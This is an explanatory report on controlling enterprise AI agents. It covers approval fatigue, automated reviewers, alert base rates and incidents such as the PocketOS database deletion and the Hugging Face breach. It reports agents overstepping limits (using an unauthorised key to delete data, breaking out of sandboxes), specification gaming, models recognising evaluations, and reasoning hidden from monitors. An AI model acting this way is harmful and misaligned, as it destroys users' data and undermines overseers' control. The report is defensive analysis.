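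Other tasks fail because their most important detail has to come from an untrusted source. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, for example, the payment details are in an untrusted file, so a strict policy blocks the payment whether the file is genuine or forged.

### When a supplier really has changed banks

The invoice agent faces the same problem when the paper supplier moves to a new bank and emails its new account number. A payment system that accepts only accounts on file will block the next payment to the supplier, just as it would block a payment to the fraudster. The supplier has to wait for its money until someone in finance calls the phone number on file and updates the record.

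The cost of this rule depends on how many payments it stops. Suppose the company receives 12,000 invoices a year, 60 suppliers change banks, and the model obeys six of 200 malicious invoices, as in the earlier example of yearly losses. The rule then stops 60 genuine payments and six fraudulent ones. If checking each payment takes half an hour of staff time at £40 an hour, the checks cost £1,320 a year. If the phone calls expose the frauds, the rule prevents that example's loss of about £25,000.

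Every blocked payment would count as a failed task on a benchmark, but in this company a person completes the genuine ones a little later, and they make up only 0.5% of invoices. A careful clerk would have made the same phone call before the company used agents.

With these numbers, the rule costs more than it saves once models improve enough to obey fewer than about one malicious invoice in 700. But that calculation uses an average loss, so a company that sometimes pays invoices of £400,000 would still have good reason to keep the rule. The rule would cost much more for an agent whose main job is to act on documents from outsiders, since it might stop most of the agent's work.

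### Graduated autonomy

A company can choose graduated autonomy as a middle course between a ban and full independence. An agent starts with little authority and gains more as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this approach, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw an agent's access. Clinton's similar default at Anthropic is to enable an agent for a small group, watch its records, then extend access.

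The agencies don't specify how much evidence is enough. For the invoice agent, a deployer might use stages like these:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for staff to check and make | 3,000 drafts in a row with the right account and amount |
| 2 | Pay accounts on file up to £500 each and £5,000 a day | Several months without a wrong payment, and hired attackers who fail to cause one |
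| 3 | Pay accounts on file up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day | None; staff continue to approve new accounts and contracts |

As with the 3,000 failed attack campaigns, 3,000 representative drafts without an error would suggest an error rate below 0.1%. This would be little evidence of resistance to fraud, because perhaps nobody attacked the agent during that time. Testers should therefore send the agent both forged and realistic genuine notices of changed bank details, and record how many frauds get through and how many real suppliers it delays. The first stage also works only if staff read the drafts carefully.

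Evidence can also go out of date. Anthropic's incident agent began asking another agent for code fixes when only its model had changed, so a deployer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or adds a tool. Clinton concludes that companies should base limits on an agent's access and actions, because assumptions about what its current model can do may soon be wrong. The agencies suggest automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the invoice agent tried to pay an unknown account, for example, it could return to the first stage until someone had investigated.

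Graduated autonomy doesn't settle how much autonomy an agent should eventually have. The agencies want human approval before any high-impact action, which might keep the invoice agent at the first stage permanently. Clinton expects companies to adopt agents that hold their own accounts and work for days at a time.

### Data that could settle the dispute

Benchmarks count tasks and attacks, but a company needs to compare usefulness and security in terms of money and time. For each agent, it would have to record the hours saved, the legitimate actions blocked, how long people took to complete those actions, and any losses. It should also record failed attacks, because a year without losses may only mean that nobody attacked the agent.

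A large company could loosen limits in some departments before others, in random order, and compare the results. It should search for unapproved agents throughout. If the departments with strict limits lost much less and completed nearly as much work, the agencies' advice would look sound for ordinary businesses. If those departments had many more unapproved agents and similar losses, Clinton would be right that refusal backfires.

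Serious losses are probably too rare for one company to measure. An insurer or government agency could combine confidential reports from many companies, including how many agents each one runs, so researchers could calculate loss rates. Commercial data would still not answer the question for everyone the agencies advise. Their guidance is partly for operators of critical infrastructure, and savings on invoice processing are little help in deciding how much risk a power company should accept.

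## Can people supervise agents at the speed they work?

Graduated autonomy works only if someone reads the agent's drafts, and many other measures also depend on a person. Exceptions to a rule against new bank accounts go to the finance department, and alerts from a monitoring system go to an analyst. If those people click "approve" without reading, or open the alert after the money has left, the measures protect the company much less than they were designed to.

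### The case for human approval

A person often has information that the agent and its software lack. The head of accounts payable may know that the company is disputing the paper supplier's last delivery, even if no system records the dispute. She can also refuse an action that nobody thought to forbid.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls human oversight "a critical safeguard" in a July notice about an OpenAI test in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that one confirmation step can catch errors caused by bad reasoning, misunderstood instructions or prompt injection.

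Some experimental evidence supports asking people to approve actions as they come up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who answered permission requests this way refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Among the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of these actions. People probably find it easier to judge a specific action than to foresee it.

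People can also supervise agents without approving each step. In Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its agents, use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

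### Approving without reading

Critics reply that people soon stop reading the requests. The Forum itself warns that users may passively click through some forms of approval, which could create an "illusion of oversight".

Claude Code can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Such a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still accept 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests.

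A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of them. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session.

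Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than employees would, because the project wasn't theirs, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated replacement for human approval. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence against relying on routine approval clicks to stop dangerous commands.

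People did better in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with a minimal prompt. But half the requests were unsafe, and reviewing requests was the participants' only job. In ordinary work, dangerous requests are rare and interrupt other tasks.

A company can increase the share of dangerous requests among those a person reviews by sending them fewer safe ones. In the earlier example of a company with 12,000 invoices a year, a clerk who had to approve every payment would see six fraudulent ones, or one in 2,000. If the clerk had to approve only payments to new accounts, the same six would be among 66 requests, or one in 11.

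### What an approval request should show

A bare approval request often omits the facts that make an action dangerous. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. A supplier's note contains an injection that makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

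Hossain and colleagues showed such requests to 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
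| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the steps that proved it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The sample was too small to be sure that the last screen worked better than the full log. People still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and the extra reading takes time. Someone who answered 200 requests a day at 33 seconds each would spend nearly two hours on them.

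OpenAI would show reviewers the resource an action affects, as well as its effect and destination. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. For the invoice agent, a useful request might read: "Pay £8,000 to an account ending 7719. The number comes from an email and is not in the vendor file. The bank may be unable to return the money." A clerk who sees only "Allow the payment tool?" has no reason to call and check the account number.

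Commands are harder to describe because their effects depend on other files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but another project defines it so that it deletes the source code and its history.

Caper, a system from Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of Anthropic's own reviewer. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and on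 a broader set it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for example by writing code that does no harm until it runs outside the isolated copy.

This method works better for files than for payments. A bank transfer takes effect outside the sandbox, so the system can preview it but can't undo it once it has run.

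### Automated reviewers

Caper and Claude Code's auto mode both use a model to make decisions. In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For riskier actions, a reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's requests. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision, or the documents the agent has read, so an injection in them can't reach it directly. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

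In tests Anthropic published in March, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In August, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

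An independent test gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Their reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope. Over three rounds with the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, then 10, then 16.

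Most of these failures occurred because the relevant rule was unstated. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, it appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. No reviewer could reliably guess such a rule, and using stronger models as reviewers brought no real improvement. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of review and the product treats a refusal as a block.

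When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked less legitimate work. The agents then proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs. The rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy manager's would be. But the result suggests that deployers should write down what a request like "pay the overdue invoices" excludes before spending money on a better reviewer.

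### One attack in 10,000 sessions

When attacks are rare, people who answer alerts may spend most of their time on false alarms, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless sessions. It would raise about one true alert and 100 false ones a day. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take about 17 hours of analyst time a day.

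If b is the share of sessions that are malicious, s the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that set it off, the proportion of alerts that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

In this example, only about 1% of alerts are real attacks. Catching every attack would barely change that share, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless sessions. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

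Checking each alert again before it reaches a person can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's reviewer does this with a quick first check and a slower second one. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower one cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If these rates applied to the 10,000 sessions, the company would have 40 false alarms a day instead of 850, but would miss more than twice as many attacks.

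A company could also examine only the sessions in which an agent reads outside text and can do something consequential. If 1,000 sessions qualified, including the malicious one, the original detector would raise only ten false alarms. But the company would miss attacks that began elsewhere, such as a payment based on a false note in the agent's memory.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. Without a record of what each command did, the model in Wu and colleagues' tests blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to dangerous ones. With the record, it blocked 1.0%, and fewer of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. To get this record, the company has to run every command in a sandbox first.

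Not every alarm needs a person to review it, because an agent that is blocked usually just tries something else. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, so sending every block to an analyst would produce at least 1,000 alerts per 10,000 sessions. The share of false positives can also be lower than the example suggests when analysts look for more common problems. Only about half of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts were false positives, probably because exposed passwords are much more common than attacks.

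### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Even a correct alert may come too late. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found another key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

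Little was visible in time to stop the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the request carried a valid key and looked like one from any automated script. Crane noticed the deletion quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But nobody could have stepped in while it was happening, since participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 seconds to answer even the shortest prompt.

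Several measures could have prevented the loss. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a key. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. On Railway's website, customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. The agent later produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, though this is weak evidence of why it acted.

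More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the database, too late to help the firms that Saturday, and extended the 48-hour undo period to its programming interface.

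Anthropic describes a case in which automated review prevented damage. During a long session on the company's own systems, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, and its March post also lists failures, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code.

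### Comparing the remedies

The PocketOS case is a useful test of the main proposals because it shows when each one could have taken effect, whether before, during or after those nine seconds.

| Remedy | What it could have done at PocketOS | Needs a second model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for consequential actions only | Shown someone the deletion before it ran | No, if fixed rules choose the actions | The person may approve it anyway |
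| Automated reviewer | Blocked the deletion | Yes | It may misjudge what the user allowed |
| Pre-approved containment | Suspended the key when the agent first misused it | No, if a fixed rule triggers it | It may act too late or stop legitimate work |
| Reversible actions | Restored the database within minutes | No | Nobody can take back leaked data |
| Rehearsed response | Revealed beforehand that the usable backup was three months old | No | It prevents nothing by itself |

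An automated reviewer may fail on the same cases as the agent it checks. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used one model for both jobs, and the other two products each used two models from the same developer. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one way for an error to spread, but both models can still lack the same rule. OpenAI advises never relying on an advisory check alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. Human approval has the same weakness if a model decides which actions a person sees.

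Software can carry out containment faster than a person can. OpenAI would limit automatic containment to narrow actions that people have approved in advance, and leave ambiguous incidents to human judgement. For example, the payment system could suspend the invoice agent as soon as the agent requested a payment to an unknown account. An attacker could exploit such a rule to halt a company's payments, so the rule should suspend as little as possible and the company should know how to restart the agent.

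Making an action reversible for a set period helps only if people notice the damage before the period ends. A 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed within minutes. A company that pays a fraudster may not find out until the real supplier complains a month later. Holding all payments for a month would be impractical, but holding the first payment to a changed account for a few days might be reasonable. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted files.

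Drills show whether these measures work under pressure. OpenAI recommends that companies rehearse at least two incidents before giving agents broad autonomy: a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The company should write down who responds, how they stop the agent and what has to happen before it restarts. For the invoice agent, a tester could request a payment to a dummy account at two in the morning and time how long staff take to notice it, stop the agent and confirm that its credentials no longer work. The drill should end with restoring real data from a backup, because PocketOS didn't find out how old its backup was until it needed it.

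Most of the studies above measure how a person or model judges individual requests. Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions comes closer to measuring harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

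A fairer comparison would randomly assign the mode within one company and count the damage left after any repairs. It would also record how often dangerous requests arise in ordinary work, how many people stop, and how long responders take after an alert to stop the agent from doing more harm. Hidden test requests, like the one Anthropic's testers saw, could show whether employees still read requests after months of routine approvals.

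## Does securing enterprise agents make AI safer more widely?

Companies limit what their agents can do and drill their staff mainly to prevent fraud and accidents. AI safety researchers worry more broadly about misalignment, where an agent pursues something its developer or user did not intend, whether or not an attacker is involved. They fear that a capable enough misaligned model could do damage far beyond what finance departments plan for. Opinions differ on whether securing an invoice agent helps prevent that.

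Some people expect securing enterprise agents to make AI much safer more widely, because a limit enforced outside the model works regardless of why the agent misbehaves. Others think it would help only partly, because a company's controls don't cover models still inside an AI lab, and those controls may encourage faster deployment. Still others think society should put more effort into withstanding the failures that nobody prevents.

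### Harm without an attacker

An Australian case from August 2026 shows how an agent can do harm without being attacked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for the booking but hadn't approved this way of getting it, and the agent could not undo the change.

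The Australian Signals Directorate linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically meets its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. Training the assistant to resist prompt injection would not have helped, but two ordinary checks on the gym's server probably would have. Regardless of why a request was made, one check would refuse bookings outside the permitted period, and the other would stop one customer's software from altering another customer's record.

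The rule that the invoice agent may pay only accounts on file would also work if training had rewarded the model for clearing invoices quickly, so that it now clears them even when the account looks wrong. The Frontier Model Forum wrote its guidance mainly about attacks, but notes that the same layers of control may also prevent accidental harm from agents that depart from what their users intended.

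Deployment also produces evidence that a laboratory can't. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports signs from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so. An agent that has handled thousands of real invoices, with real money and months of saved notes, has faced situations that no test designer thought of. If it starts paying suppliers early to clear a backlog, a good trace will show where it departed from its task.

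That evidence helps people outside the company only if the company shares it. It also arrives after the event, which is acceptable for a mistaken payment but not for irreversible harm.

### What enterprise controls miss

Much security practice assumes that the attacker is outside the system. Even systems built to handle a deceived model usually trust the agent's own planning. In FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling data by its origin, whatever the planning model writes before it sees outside text counts as trusted. If that model produced a wrong account number on its own, the label check would accept it, because no outsider had influenced the number. Only checking the number against the vendor file would stop the payment. Training against prompt injection has an even narrower use, since it teaches a model to ignore instructions from outsiders, and a misaligned model's goal doesn't come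 from an outsider.

This criticism applies less to permissions and logs. Security teams also plan for dishonest employees, who already have valid credentials and know how the company works. The Forum lists agents inside an organisation as potential insider threats.

A second limitation is that a customer's controls begin late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. A customer's controls cover only the last. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) maintains that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. If so, even a perfectly secured invoice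 agent guards against only the less likely source of catastrophe. AI laboratories can still use the same methods, because they also run agents on their own systems.

Better security might also increase total risk by making companies more willing to deploy agents. If new controls cut the expected harm from each agent by 90% and companies respond by running 20 times as many, total expected harm doubles. The International Data Corporation's forecast implies about 77 times as many agents in 2030 as in 2025. With that many agents, expected harm per agent would have to fall by nearly 99% to keep the total constant.

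Security can't be responsible for all of that growth, and many employees would use agents without it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that the use of AI in American critical infrastructure is already growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. That suggests companies aren't waiting for good controls before they deploy. This objection depends on how many deployments go ahead only because the controls improved, and nobody seems to have measured that.

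### OpenAI's remedies after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI laboratory test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had left its production safeguards off to measure what the models could do, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into another company. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

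OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Many of the remedies are familiar from enterprise security.

| OpenAI's remedy | Use by other companies |
|---|---|
| Lists of approved network destinations, with two independent layers of enforcement | Lists and firewalls are standard; two independent layers are a stricter version |
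| Virtual machines for all high-risk code | An established way to run untrusted software |
| Sensors on machines, and decoys that raise an alarm when touched | Both are established security tools |
| Models that check agents' reasoning and actions for misalignment | Newer, though Uber's detector reads both to find attacks and leaks |
| Tools that halt every test of a given type | Similar to stopping an agent and its helpers |
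| Rewards and tests for alignment throughout training | Only a model's developer can do this |

OpenAI also examined whether its usual safeguards would have helped. Its cybersecurity filters would have flagged the models' high-risk responses. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test to less than 1% of its earlier level. An automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

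These results are encouraging for customers who keep the safeguards on. However, OpenAI was testing its own products against an incident it already understood, and the reviewer flags most of the dangerous actions but misses some.

The new response procedures are also stricter than most of the drills described earlier. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. That would have been too slow for the PocketOS incident, which took nine seconds. But OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, which would have left people time to act.

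By November, OpenAI was training models without internet access, and monitoring software would halt training automatically if a model got online. The company could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors every internal use that involves tools. A security incident had shown that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own.

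Outside observers disagree about what kind of failure this was. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls it a classic failure of isolation. Engineers have long assumed that any sandbox will eventually fail, and Horatau thinks OpenAI did not build for that. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat its problem as "mostly prosaic".

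Weak isolation explains how the models in the incident could reach another company's systems, but not why they broke into them. OpenAI's plan addresses both, but a deployer can copy only the measures for isolation, monitoring and response.

### Controls that don't need the agent's cooperation

Each aim of enterprise security also serves a purpose in AI safety, up to a point.

| Aim | Safety purpose | Where it stops helping |
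|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Noticing that an agent is pursuing something nobody asked for, and finding out why | The agent acts where nobody is recording, or the records no longer reveal what drives it |
| Controllability | Capping the harm from any unwanted action, and stopping the agent | The agent finds a route its designers missed, or does harm through permitted actions |
| Exploitation resistance | Preventing outsiders from directing a capable agent | The unwanted goal comes from the model itself |

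Those who expect a large benefit and those who expect a partial one disagree mainly about which controls still work if an agent does not cooperate and is more capable than its designers expected. The last column covers this question.

Written instructions and training a model to ask when it is unsure both depend on the model's cooperation. The Codex result shows how much these measures can achieve with a model that generally follows instructions, as most of the agents that companies use today probably do. It offers no assurance that they would work with a model that doesn't.

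Other controls work without the agent's cooperation. An invoice agent can't spend money through a payment system that rejects its request, use a key the company has revoked, or delete a backup it can't reach. These controls fail when the software has a flaw or the company has overlooked a way around them, and a more capable agent is more likely to find either one. In a harmless example from Anthropic, an agent without email passed on a message through a calendar invitation.

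Designers can make an agent easier to secure by giving it fewer tools. An agent with four tools can combine them in 64 sequences of three calls. With 40 tools, there are 64,000 such sequences, and no security team will review them all. A short list of permitted actions therefore protects better against an unexpectedly capable agent than a long list of forbidden ones, although it also makes the agent less useful.

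The case for enterprise controls is strong for a narrow agent with few connections, but much weaker for an agent that can write and run any program, because the software around it has to withstand any program the model can write. AI laboratories use agents of this second kind for much of their work.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

Estimates of how often models misbehave depend heavily on what people count as misbehavior. Mills reported for Axios in September (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around guardrails and leaving sandboxes. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

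The number needs several caveats. It came from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts. Many of the episodes happened in tests, some of which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm. Developers also run so many tests that even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. In one set of tests, where the task was impossible without leaving the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

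Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had been flagged. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in about 120 million transcripts, and no others as serious. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of episodes in the Axios report, but it counts only the most severe kind.

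All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by one partner, with some of the usual safeguards off. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Anthropic found the omission while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A company that relies on its logs to rule out misbehaviour should expect its first search to be incomplete too.

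The rate was much higher in another test, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That 21% rate can't be applied to an invoice agent with four tools and no reason to attack anything, but it does suggest that expecting good behaviour isn't enough when a capable model has a difficult goal and an open network.

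### Why the risk is still low

METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment is some of the best evidence on how much current safeguards contribute. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

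The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The reason for a low risk matters because it affects how long the risk will stay low. For illustration, let m be the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, c the chance that it is capable of succeeding if nothing stops it, and s the chance that the safeguards fail. The overall risk is

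m × c × s.

If m is 10%, c is 0.1% and s is 50%, the risk is one in 20,000. If c rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes one in 200. Enterprise controls mainly reduce s. Halving s would halve the risk, but if c also rose a hundredfold, the risk would still be fifty times higher than before. A more capable model would probably also get past more safeguards, which would raise s.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's reviewers, who had far more access to private data, again agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's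 early-warning threshold for automated research.

This supports the view that enterprise security has so far made only a partial contribution to wider AI safety. If a leading developer's own safeguards are not the main reason the risk is low, an ordinary deployer's weaker controls are very unlikely to be. Those controls may still be useful, and may matter more once limited capability no longer keeps the risk low.

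### Reading a model's internal activity

One of OpenAI's main remedies, monitoring what agents write as they reason, may become less reliable as models improve. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

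Anthropic is therefore building monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Some of this work translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a method in which one copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing.

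Suppose the invoice agent pays an invoice early and writes only "payment due". A description of its activations might mention clearing a backlog, which would give an investigator reason to look for other early payments. For anyone worried about an uncooperative model, the main attraction is that the agent wouldn't have to report its reasons honestly, or at all.

A basic weakness of the method is that training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions still became more informative during training in all three models they tested, and they checked their audit findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on translation tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

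A company that rents its model can ask the developer whether such a monitor is running and whether the company will receive alerts about its own agents. Companies that use open models have more choice, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for several such models. Even a perfect description would only alert the company, which would still need a way to stop the payment.

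### Resilience across society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a broad range of defences that includes aligning models but doesn't rely on it alone. They call resilience across society the most neglected of these defences and want it to be central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one careful developer or deployer can't protect everyone, because somebody else will run a similar model with fewer precautions.

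The idea predates the recent incidents. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to managing AI risk tried to change how developers build and release capabilities. It proposed also strengthening society's ability to adapt, and included loss of control to AI decision-makers among the dangers that adaptation should address.

In the gym case, the customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no contract with the assistant's developer or its user, and could not inspect the agent's logs or limit its permissions. Better checks in the gym's software would have protected that customer from any agent, as well as from a person doing the same thing by hand. Similarly, a bank might guard against invoice fraud by comparing the account holder's name with the supplier's before releasing a payment, which would help even companies that had never secured their agents.

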